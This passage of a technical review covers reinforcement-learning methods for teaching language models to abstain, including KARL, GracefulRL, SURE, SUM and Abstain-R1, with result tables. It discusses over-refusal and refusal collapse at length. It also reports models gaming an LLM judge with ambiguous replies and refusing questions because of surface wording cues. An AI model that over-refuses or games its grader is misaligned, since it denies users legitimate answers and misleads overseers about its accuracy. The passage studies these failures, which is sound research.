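Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, on hard mathematics problems. The prompt included an instruction to answer only if certain, but before training, only 0.03% of the model's responses were "I don't know". At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight attempts would contain a refusal. After training with rewards of +1 for a right answer, −0.25 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, the model got 66% of the problems right, up from 46%, and refused none.

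Refusals can also disappear during training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Google queries from Natural Questions with a reward for right answers only, and it stopped refusing. They then switched to a reward that favoured refusing when every answer failed, but the model no longer produced any refusals to reward, so it never refused again. Guan and colleagues' hindsight refusals are one way to supply the missing refusals.

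### When every attempt is wrong or a refusal

The opposite problem arises when a model sometimes refuses but rarely finds the right answer. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong, with a reward of −1 each, and one is a refusal, with a reward of 0. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Under GRPO, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, so training makes refusing more likely.

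Lowering the refusal's reward doesn't help. If it drops from 0 to −0.9, the mean becomes −0.9875 and the standard deviation becomes 0.033, which leaves the refusal's advantage at +2.65. For any group of f wrong answers and u refusals, the advantages are

refusal: √(f/u), wrong answer: −√(u/f).

The size of the reward cancels out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero, so it matters only that a refusal earns more than a wrong answer.

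This is the right lesson for a question the model can't answer. But early in training, the model may not distinguish that question from ones it could answer, in which case the update makes it refuse those too. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among the mixed groups that contained a refusal, the most common kind had only wrong answers and refusals.

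Once a model refuses nearly everything, it has little chance to recover. If it refuses 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight responses contain only refusals, so it learns nothing from them. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest batch size, 64 questions, the model soon refused everything and stopped learning.

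Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained their Wikipedia search agent by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of successful searches. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. With no reward for refusing, the model reached 49.3% accuracy. With a refusal reward of just 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the test questions and got none right.

The break-even confidence there was only 5%, so refusing everything was far from the best policy. GRPO's rescaling can explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. A model that hasn't yet learned to search will often produce groups with no right answer, and in those groups a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as a reward of 0.9.

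### When refusing everything earns more than answering everything

In other cases, the reward itself favours refusing every question over trying to answer most of them. When prompted, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 38.7% of the Natural Questions test right and 55.3% wrong. With rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, that earns an average of −0.17 per question, while refusing everything earns zero. Refusing only the questions whose answers it doesn't know would earn more, but the model would first have to learn which ones those are.

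Jha and colleagues varied the refusal reward on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the Granite model was right on 48% of the questions it answered, and the larger Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on 71%. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning and the break-even confidence for each reward.

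| Refusal reward | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / refused | Qwen: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite's refusals jumped from 7% to 78% when the break-even confidence rose from 0.375 to 0.5, passing the model's overall accuracy of 48%. Qwen's accuracy was above every break-even confidence in the table, and its refusals rose more gradually. So a reward that makes one model moderately cautious can make a weaker one refuse most questions. This may also help explain why CaRL's added refusals didn't lead to mass refusal on Countdown. The original Qwen3-8B gave more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones on those puzzles, so answering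 earned a higher average reward than refusing.

The table also allows a rough estimate of over-refusal, because neither model refused at a reward of −0.5. Compared with that setting, Granite at a reward of 0 gave 34.1 points fewer right answers and 44.8 points fewer wrong ones. About 43% of the answers it lost were therefore right, compared with 49% of all its answers at −0.5, so it did hardly better than refusing at random. Qwen at +0.3 was much more selective, since 30% of the answers it lost were right, compared with 61% of all its answers at −0.5. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

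On the mathematics problems, where Granite never refused on its own, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and refused 39%. The model they trained by reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the model that refused got 31 percentage points fewer right and only 8 fewer wrong. Jha and colleagues describe the loss as modest, but they compare with the original model, which got 46% right. Some of the 31-point drop may be damage to the model's mathematical ability, since the random labels trained it to refuse problems regardless of whether it could solve them.

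Training that started from hindsight refusals did no better. With the same reward, the model got 21.3% of the mathematics problems right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the refusal rate, which reached about 60% after fine-tuning on hindsight labels.

### KARL's two kinds of question

KARL's reward for an attempt depends on how the model's other attempts turn out. If at least one of eight attempts is right, a right answer earns +1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns −1. If none is right, a refusal earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Because the rule depends on the model's current attempts, the boundary moves as the model learns.

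This rule discourages the model from refusing questions that it can only occasionally answer. At a pass rate of 20%, a group of eight answers contains at least one right answer 83% of the time, and in those groups KARL penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer. The two rules are equally likely to apply at a pass rate of about 8%. By contrast, the fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1 favours refusing whenever the pass rate is below 50%.

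The new reward doesn't prevent early collapse by itself, because training still favours refusing in groups with no right answer. Gao and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and the other half use a reward for right answers only, which gives the model time to improve before it learns to refuse. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

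Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and compared KARL with other rewards, including the fixed three-way reward of TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. The TruthRL figures below come from Gao and colleagues' own run of that reward. The table gives percentages on Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / refused | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / refused |
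|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to abstain if unsure | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL gave fewer wrong answers and more right answers than the prompted model. But as with CaRL, a comparison with the model rewarded only for right answers better shows how many right answers were lost to refusing. For Llama, KARL gave 13.6 points fewer right answers than that model, a loss of 24%, compared with 38% for TruthRL's reward. For Qwen, the losses were 29% with KARL and 68% with TruthRL's reward. If all these models learned equally well, the losses are due to over-refusal, and KARL causes less of it than TruthRL's reward but still a substantial amount.

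Whether KARL is better overall depends on how harmful wrong answers are. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives Llama 26.0 points under KARL and 23.4 under the fixed reward. KARL therefore scores higher even on the reward that the fixed-reward model was trained to maximise. The fixed reward made Qwen refuse most questions, which was the better policy on this measure, with 6.8 points against 2.1 under KARL.

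The choice of training questions also affects how often the model refuses and how accurate it is. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions that it initially got right about 90% of the time, it refused 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Almost every group of answers to such training questions contains a right one, so KARL penalizes nearly every refusal. Training on questions that the model initially got right about 10% of the time worked much better, with 43.0% of the test questions right and 18.4% wrong.

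The group size, or number of attempts per question, also affects the boundary. With four attempts instead of eight, the model is more likely to miss an answer it could have found. Refusals rose from 40.6% to 56.8%, and right answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%. Increasing the group size to 16 made little difference.

Gao and colleagues also found that models could exploit the language model that judged their responses. When this judge alone sorted responses into right, wrong and refused, training encouraged ambiguous replies that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't. The researchers therefore searched for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sent only the remaining responses to the judge.

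### A separate refusal reward for each question

Zhang and colleagues address the problem by giving each question its own refusal reward. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent answers the question correctly. If that share is p, the basic refusal reward is

1 − pᵞ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With γ at 0.2, refusing earns 0.02 on a question the agent gets right 90% of the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. The method treats any lower pass rate as 5%, so at this setting the basic reward never exceeds 0.45. The final reward can be higher or lower, because the method raises the refusal rewards when a batch contains fewer refusals than expected and lowers them when it contains more.

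The courage factor, γ, sets the boundary. Before the batch-level correction, the average reward for answering is p, so the agent should answer when p is greater than 1 − pᵞ. The break-even confidence is 0.5 when γ is 1 and about 0.25 when γ is 0.2.

This prevented the collapse. With γ at 0.2 and no example searches, the agent got 45.9% of the questions right and refused 24.6%. An agent trained with no refusal reward got 49.3% right.

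Teaching the agent to search before reinforcement learning can also prevent collapse. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 example runs from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning with a fixed refusal reward then produced moderate refusal rates. Without reinforcement learning, the share of refusals in the training data had made little difference. The table shows averages over three test sets for agents first fine-tuned on these runs, with wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

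| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| Per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| Per question, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

With γ at 0.2, the agent gave 4.1 points more right answers than with a fixed reward of 0.2, and only 0.6 points more wrong ones. Compared with no refusal reward, it gave 2.3 points fewer right answers and 15.7 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the break-even confidence is above 0.13. The advantage over a fixed reward was smaller at more cautious settings.

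Unlike KARL, the method needs a preliminary run over all the training questions. It measures each pass rate only once, so if the agent later learns to answer a question, the basic reward still reflects its old ability. The batch-level correction can't identify which questions have changed.

### Keeping the incentive to answer

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to maximizing average reward, the usual objective in reinforcement learning. They consider any task with a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing a change to a database. Success earns a reward of 1, the fallback earns c, and an error earns 0, so attempting the task has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when the chance of success is above c.

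They demonstrate the problem with a small neural network that navigates mazes. It can try to reach a goal or go to a safe square that is always easy to reach. When the reward for the safe square was 0.4, the network soon went there every time, under both GRPO and RLOO, a related method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so that rescaling can't be the only cause of the collapse. Under RLOO, the network stopped going to the safe square when the reward for it was 0.1, and always went there when the reward was 0.3 or more.

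The average reward changes very little when a nearly nonexistent success rate rises slightly, so a model that almost always falls back gets only a tiny incentive to try again. GracefulRL, the researchers' method, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. A logarithm rises steeply near zero, so a small increase in a very low success rate now counts for much more.

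Suppose a model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time, and c is 0.4. If we simplify the model to one adjustable score per outcome, the incentive to raise the score for success is about 100 times as strong under GracefulRL (0.59) as under the average reward (0.006).

The new objective keeps the same break-even confidence but makes the boundary more gradual. Let a be the probability that the model answers and p the chance that its answer is right, so that p_S = ap and p_E = a(1 − p). The objective is highest when

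a = (1 − c) / (1 − p),

or when a = 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. The model should therefore always answer when p is at least c. Below c, it should answer less often as p falls, whereas the average reward would have it never answer. With c at 0.8, it should answer a question with a pass rate of 0.5 in 40% of attempts.

Arora and colleagues prove that the incentive remains when gradients are exact, but training estimates gradients from a limited number of attempts. If none of the attempts at a question succeeds, the part of the objective that encourages success contributes nothing to that update. More attempts per question make this less likely, and they improved performance in the maze experiments.

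The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. Each model learned five levels of caution, from c = 0 to c = 0.8, with a sentence in the prompt specifying the level. On AIME competition problems, the 4B model's error rate was 79.1% at the least cautious setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. If the least cautious setting produced no refusals, its success rate was 20.9%, so the most cautious setting lost about 15% of the right answers, a small loss for a 70-point drop in errors. Both results come from the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain the gap.

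By contrast, the 1.7B model trained with RLOO and c at 0.4 came to refuse every training problem. GracefulRL reached 21% success with 58% refusals. Its models' reasoning also included explanations for the refusals, such as statements that the model couldn't recall a technique or had found a mistake.

In Minesweeper, the fallback reward even improved success. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to reveal squares without hitting a mine, and counted a game as a fallback if it ended safely but unfinished. With c at 0.5, the model completed 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% when only success earned a reward. The researchers suggest that avoiding mines kept the model in positions it could still win from.

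They also tested the mathematics model on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from many subjects. Its average F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The higher score is weak evidence of a better boundary, because a model that refused everything would score 0.667 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. A score of 0.677 on such a test could mean that the model refused 60% of the unanswerable questions and 17% of the answerable ones, or that it refused 90% of the unanswerable questions and 76% of the answerable ones.

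### Answering first and judging afterwards

A model can also abstain without withholding its answer. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, have the model answer every question and then add "sure" or "unsure". They count "unsure" as abstaining, and an application can discard those answers. This removes part of the collapse problem because even an "unsure" response contains an answer that can earn a reward if it is correct.

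For each training question, the model gives ten responses, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward for "sure" when its answer belongs to a group of at least five, and for "unsure" when the group is smaller. It earns a separate reward for correct answers. The confidence reward applies to each response separately, so if six responses agree and four differ, the model learns to be sure of the six and unsure of the four.

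Without the reward for right answers, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and calling them "unsure". The confidence reward also encourages the model to be sure of mistakes it makes consistently.

An and Xu trained two models on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on ParaRel and three other datasets. The table compares the accuracy of the original models, which didn't abstain, with their accuracy after training with the new reward and after R-Tuning.

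| Test | Llama3-8B: original | Llama3-8B: R-Tuning | Llama3-8B: confidence reward | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Qwen2.5-7B: R-Tuning | Qwen2.5-7B: confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 | 44.1 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 15.1 | 51.3 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 4.5 | 20.4 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 | 68.8 | 19.9 | 58.0 |

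The reward increased accuracy on ParaRel, probably because the models also became better at the kind of question they practised. Accuracy fell on the other three datasets, but much less than under R-Tuning. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 37.1% to 21.7%, so it no longer gave a confident right answer to many questions it used to get right.

### Does rewarding shorter reasoning help?

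Reasoning models often keep working on a question after noticing that it lacks necessary information. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning on unanswerable questions to identify the gap. Their method, SURE, rewards a model for stopping there. The reward is

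0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 5, reasons for 20 sentences and then correctly abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns 0.92.

SURE needs no written refusals, but it does need unanswerable questions. These made up about 60% of the training questions, and abstaining on them counted as correct. The researchers trained four reasoning models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and compared SURE with two simpler rewards, one based on accuracy alone and the other on accuracy minus a length penalty.

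All three rewards made the models abstain on a larger share of the unanswerable questions. The paper's results section reports that SURE increased this share by 17.5 points on average, although the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with the accuracy reward and 9 with the length penalty. SURE also made the reasoning 44% shorter.

The accuracy reward also improved abstention, so shorter reasoning can't be the main explanation for the gains. The models had learned from unanswerable questions, where abstaining was correct. SURE's clearest advantage is that it shortens reasoning while losing fewer correct answers than a simple length penalty does.

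Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward also sets a different boundary from the others. It counts refusing an answerable question as incorrect, even if the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. It therefore trains the model to detect missing information in a question, but not to admit gaps in its own knowledge.

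## What does a model learn from questions built to be unanswerable?

Every model should decline a question that lacks a needed fact, so training on questions deliberately made unanswerable could teach a model to check whether a question has an answer, without teaching it to refuse questions it can solve. Models learn to refuse most of these questions, even when they make up only a tenth of the training data. But models also refuse some answerable questions, and it is often unclear whether they have found the flaw in an unanswerable question or just recognized its style.

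### How to spoil a question

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduces Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), a dataset built from 40,307 competition problems. The OpenAI reasoning model o3-mini made problems unanswerable in one of five ways: deleting key information, making that information ambiguous, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

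In one of the original problems, the whole numbers from 1 up to some unknown number are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415, and without the 7 the remaining 68 average 2,408/68, or 35 7/17.

The spoiled version specifies that the numbers are consecutive but doesn't give the first one. The answer could still be 7, but it could also be 37, if the numbers run from 27 to 44. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model whose training included spoiled problems worked out that the problem gave neither the first number nor how many there were, and answered "I don't know".

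Contradictions can be harder to judge. In another altered problem, a list of positions starts 1, 4 and goes up in threes, but the last position is given as 3n − 1, which is not in the sequence. A reader might take this for a misprint and solve the intended problem. Datasets of factual questions often use a third method, asking about an invented entity, as in the ALCUNA questions on which Cheng and colleagues tested their models.

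Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples by hand, with only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). They judged 87% of o3-mini's changes correct, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, which often left a problem answerable or broke it in an obvious way. So roughly one in eight of SUM's training refusals may be for problems that have an answer or are plainly broken.

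### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to refusals

Shi and colleagues first trained four models on the intact problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward, and the models almost stopped refusing. The researchers call this the "hallucination tax" and report that refusal rates could fall by more than 80%.

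They then replaced 10% of the training problems with spoiled ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. Each cell in the table gives the percentage after ordinary training, then the percentage after training with 10% spoiled problems. UMWP is a set of unanswerable word problems that people labeled, and the SUM test contains 246 problems that people checked.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
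|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP: refused | 1 / 81 | 8 / 85 | 0 / 79 | 0 / 4 |
| SUM test: refused | 1 / 73 | 2 / 90 | 0 / 75 | 0 / 1 |
| GSM8K: right | 90 / 88 | 90 / 85 | 83 / 79 | 80 / 80 |
| MATH-500: right | 70 / 70 | 72 / 72 | 43 / 40 | 70 / 70 |
| OlympiadBench: right | 25 / 23 | 25 / 23 | 11 / 9 | 23 / 22 |
| Minerva: right | 24 / 22 | 23 / 19 | 17 / 19 | 17 / 17 |
| AMC 2023: right | 55 / 47 | 57 / 50 | 15 / 12 | 57 / 47 |

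The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems, and their accuracy on answerable ones fell by an average of 2 to 4 points. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse at all.

Over-refusal may explain only part of the lost accuracy, because the results don't include how many answerable problems the models refused. The smallest model had the largest drop, 10 points on AMC 2023, but it refused just 1% of the unanswerable SUM problems, so it can't have refused many answerable ones. AMC 2023 also has only 40 problems. Training on 10% fewer solvable problems may have lowered accuracy too.

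Qwen2.5-7B still correctly answered 88% of the roughly 1,300 school-level word problems in GSM8K, so its over-refusal rate there was at most 12%. It refused 81% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP.

### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help a user fix the question. *Abstain-R1* therefore also rewards the model for identifying what is missing. One of its problems gives a condition on x and asks for x² + y without defining y. To earn the full reward, the model must decline to answer and point out that y is undefined.

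Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is trained in two stages. It first learns to imitate 4,600 responses written by DeepSeek-V3, split about evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions from mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other fields. The second stage is reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% unanswerable problems. On an answerable problem, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a refusal. On an unanswerable problem, the reward is 0 for an answer and 0.3 for a refusal, plus 0.7 if a second model judges that the refusal's explanation matches a reference.

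The table shows results on about 2,900 questions, most of them from the same collections as the first-stage data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
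| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained by reinforcement only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Trained without the penalty for needless refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

In *Abstain-R1*, the full model gave 10.3 points fewer right answers and 9.6 points fewer wrong answers on answerable questions than a model trained without unanswerable ones. So about half of its additional refusals replaced a right answer. The model trained without unanswerable questions was right on 68% of the questions it answered, which suggests that the refused questions were harder than average, but not by much. *Abstain-R1* concludes that its gains don't come at the expense of answerable questions, but it bases this on a comparison with the original model, which leaves out the right answers the model could have given if trained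 without unanswerable questions.

The training can still be worthwhile. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net loss on answerable questions is only 0.7 points, while refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 63.7 points. The training then does more good than harm even if only slightly more than one question in a hundred is unanswerable. If wrong answers do little harm, the training isn't worth the lost right answers.

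The original model already had much of the ability to refuse unanswerable questions before training. Putting five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised its refusal rate on such questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. Full training raised that rate by another 8.9 points and the rate of correct answers by 6.8 points, with slightly fewer needless refusals.

Some of the "unanswerable" questions also have a more helpful response than a refusal. One asks whether a banana or an orange comes from an apple tree. Other models answered "Apple". *Abstain-R1* treats this as a failure to abstain, but a user would probably learn more from it than from "I don't know". Requiring an explanation also makes a refusal more useful, because the model has to say that neither option fits.

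### How suspicious should a model be?

Rewards like these set a boundary of their own. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, given everything the model can detect about it, and p the chance that the model would get it right if it does have an answer. Suppose a right answer and a justified refusal each earn 1, a needless refusal earns s, and anything else earns 0. Answering then has the expected value (1 − u)p, while refusing has the expected value u + (1 − u)s. Refusing is better when

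u / (1 − u) > p − s.

The table shows how likely a question must be to have no answer before refusing is the better choice.

| Reward for a needless refusal (s) | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | any chance | 20% | 39% |
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 50% | 58% |
| −1 | 52% | 60% | 66% |

Shi and colleagues' reward sets s to 0. If a model would solve a problem one time in ten, this reward favors refusing once there is a 9% chance that the problem has been made unanswerable. The model loses little expected reward by refusing a problem it would probably get wrong anyway. So this training can lead to over-refusal of difficult problems even if every label is correct.

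*Abstain-R1* uses an s of −1, so the model should need much stronger evidence before it refuses. In its experiments, needless refusals fell from 36.2% without the penalty to 22.8% with an s of −0.5 and 20.4% with −1. The reward for explanations should also increase the certainty needed to refuse. A justified refusal earns only 0.3 if the model can't name the gap, so at p = 0.5 the model should be 83% sure that the question is unanswerable before refusing, instead of 60%.

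When a model can't tell spoiled questions from intact ones, u is the share of spoiled questions in the training data. If s is 0 and 10% of the questions are spoiled, the model should refuse only questions it gets right less than 11% of the time. If 50% are spoiled, refusing everything gets at least as much reward as answering everything, however capable the model is. The mix of training examples therefore matters here, as it does in supervised fine-tuning.

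### When half the questions have no answer

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested two mixes on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. The model reads a long document and must answer for the period in the question. For example, the actress Anna Karina was married from 1968 to 1974, so a question about her spouse in those years has an answer. The same question about 1966 to 1967 has no answer, but GPT-4o gave the name of her later husband.

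The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning after it had imitated worked examples. In the original training set, 12.4% of the easier questions were unanswerable. They also built a version with 50%. Of the 2,866 test questions, 322 were unanswerable.

| Unanswerable share in training | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 123 of 322 (38%) | 228 of 2,544 (9%) |
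| 50% | 322 of 322 (100%) | 2,544 of 2,544 (100%) |

Zhou and colleagues write that the model largely ignored abstention with the original mix, but it refused unanswerable questions about four times as often as answerable ones. A model trained only by imitation refused fewer of the unanswerable questions (28%) and more of the answerable ones (12%). With the balanced mix, Zhou and colleagues' model refused every question in the test.

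They attribute the collapse to refusing being a simpler action than answering, so the model learns it faster. Their reward also helps explain why the model had little reason to recover. A justified refusal earned 1, and an answer earned up to 2, depending on how closely it matched the reference. After training on the original mix, the model's answers to answerable questions earned about 1 on average. On balanced data, answering every question would therefore have earned about 0.5 per question, the same as refusing every question. Earlier in training, when the model's answers were worse, refusing every question would have earned more.

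The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio. The researchers balanced the data by discarding about six in seven of the answerable questions, so the model also had far fewer answerable examples to train on. They tested no share of unanswerable questions between 12.4% and 50%. *Abstain-R1* used about 30% without a collapse, though its penalty for needless refusals may have prevented one.

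### A full-scale recipe

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence also used an even split, on a much larger model, and didn't see a collapse. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team trained six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Instead of spoiling questions, the team generated factual questions and then decided which of them a model should answer:

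1. A program collects passages from openly licensed public sources.
2. A language model writes six questions about each passage, each with a short answer and a supporting quotation. Filters reject questions that reveal the answer or rely on unstated context, and check that the passage supports the answer.
3. A language model reviews each question and either keeps the reference answer or replaces it with "I don't know".
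4. The team generates four responses to each question under a prompt that allows abstention. It keeps correct answers and abstentions, and discards wrong and partly correct answers.

The review assigns "I don't know" when the answer depends on a particular record or moment, such as the calories in a product or an undated current statistic. Questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. So most of the "I don't know" questions had an answer in the source passage, but they don't give enough detail to identify the product version or date.

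The fourth step also adds a different kind of refusal, because it keeps the responding model's abstentions even when the reference answer stands. If one response is right, one abstains and two are wrong, the training data contain one answer and one refusal for an answerable question. The K2 Team presents this as a way to teach a model when to answer confidently, but a model that imitates both responses will sometimes refuse such a question. The refusals also reflect what the responding model knows. The team mostly used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 for its fine-tuning data. If it did so here, the refusals may not match what its own models know, a mismatch that made over-refusal much worse in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

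For the largest model, the team also used abstention questions in reinforcement learning. Half of the 15,000 prompts tested instruction-following and half tested factual recall. The factual half was split equally between questions the model should answer and questions it should decline. When the model should answer, a right answer earned a reward of 1, an abstention 0.25 and a wrong answer 0. When it should decline, only an abstention earned 1.

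This reward strongly favors caution. Refusing everything would earn 0.625 per factual question on average, while answering everything would earn only 0.5, even with perfect knowledge. An s of 0.25 also means that the model should refuse any question it would get right less than 25% of the time, even if the question is certainly answerable, so the reward covers unknown questions as well as unanswerable ones.

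The model nevertheless kept answering. On Omniscience, a test of factual recall, its accuracy went from 23.5% to 23.8%, and its score for avoiding hallucination rose from 15.1 to 20.8. The model could probably already tell many answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so it had a better option than refusing everything. The team then merged this model with four others, trained for tasks such as search and tool use, and the score for avoiding hallucination rose to 34.9. The abstention training can't account for all of that second gain, since the other four models had different specialties.

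### Learning the look of a spoiled question

Programs that make questions unanswerable leave them oddly or vaguely worded. One SUM problem originally asked for the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15. The altered version says only that the hands form an angle, then asks, "What is the previous angle?" Another altered problem replaces the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". A model can earn the reward by refusing any question worded this way, without checking whether it can be answered. It would then refuse clumsy but answerable questions from real users and still try to answer well-written questions that lack a necessary fact.

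Shi and colleagues tried to limit such traces. They let o3-mini choose how to make each problem unanswerable, or leave it unchanged, because some changes would have been too easy to spot, such as a clock showing 25:15. It is unclear from their results whether this worked. The high refusal rates on UMWP show that the models learned more than o3-mini's style. But the answerable problems in their tests all keep their original wording, so a model that relied on odd phrasing would still answer them normally. A better test would have o3-mini reword answerable problems while keeping them answerable, and then measure how many the model refused.

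Another check is to ask the model why it refused. Odd wording may reveal that something is wrong with a question, but not which fact is missing. The full *Abstain-R1* model gave the right reason for 81% of its refusals of unanswerable questions, which suggests that it had usually identified what was missing. The version trained only with reinforcement learning refused nearly as many of these questions but gave the right reason only 13% of the time. It may have relied on cues such as odd wording, or it may have identified what was missing without having learned to describe it.

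The subject of a question can also act as a cue. In the K2 Team's data, questions about product details or current regulations are more likely to have "I don't know" as the target. A model could learn to refuse questions on these topics in general, even those that give the date and version.

People can write unanswerable questions that are harder to spot than those a program generates. For SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading comprehension dataset, crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that closely resemble answerable ones. Such questions lack the patterns a program leaves, but hiring people to write them costs far more than prompting a model.

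### Near-miss examples

Developers can also include near-miss examples, which are answerable questions that closely resemble ones the model should refuse. One is the question about Anna Karina's spouse from 1968 to 1974. If the training data include both this period and the one that makes the question unanswerable, the name, topic and wording no longer predict whether to refuse, so the model has to use the dates.

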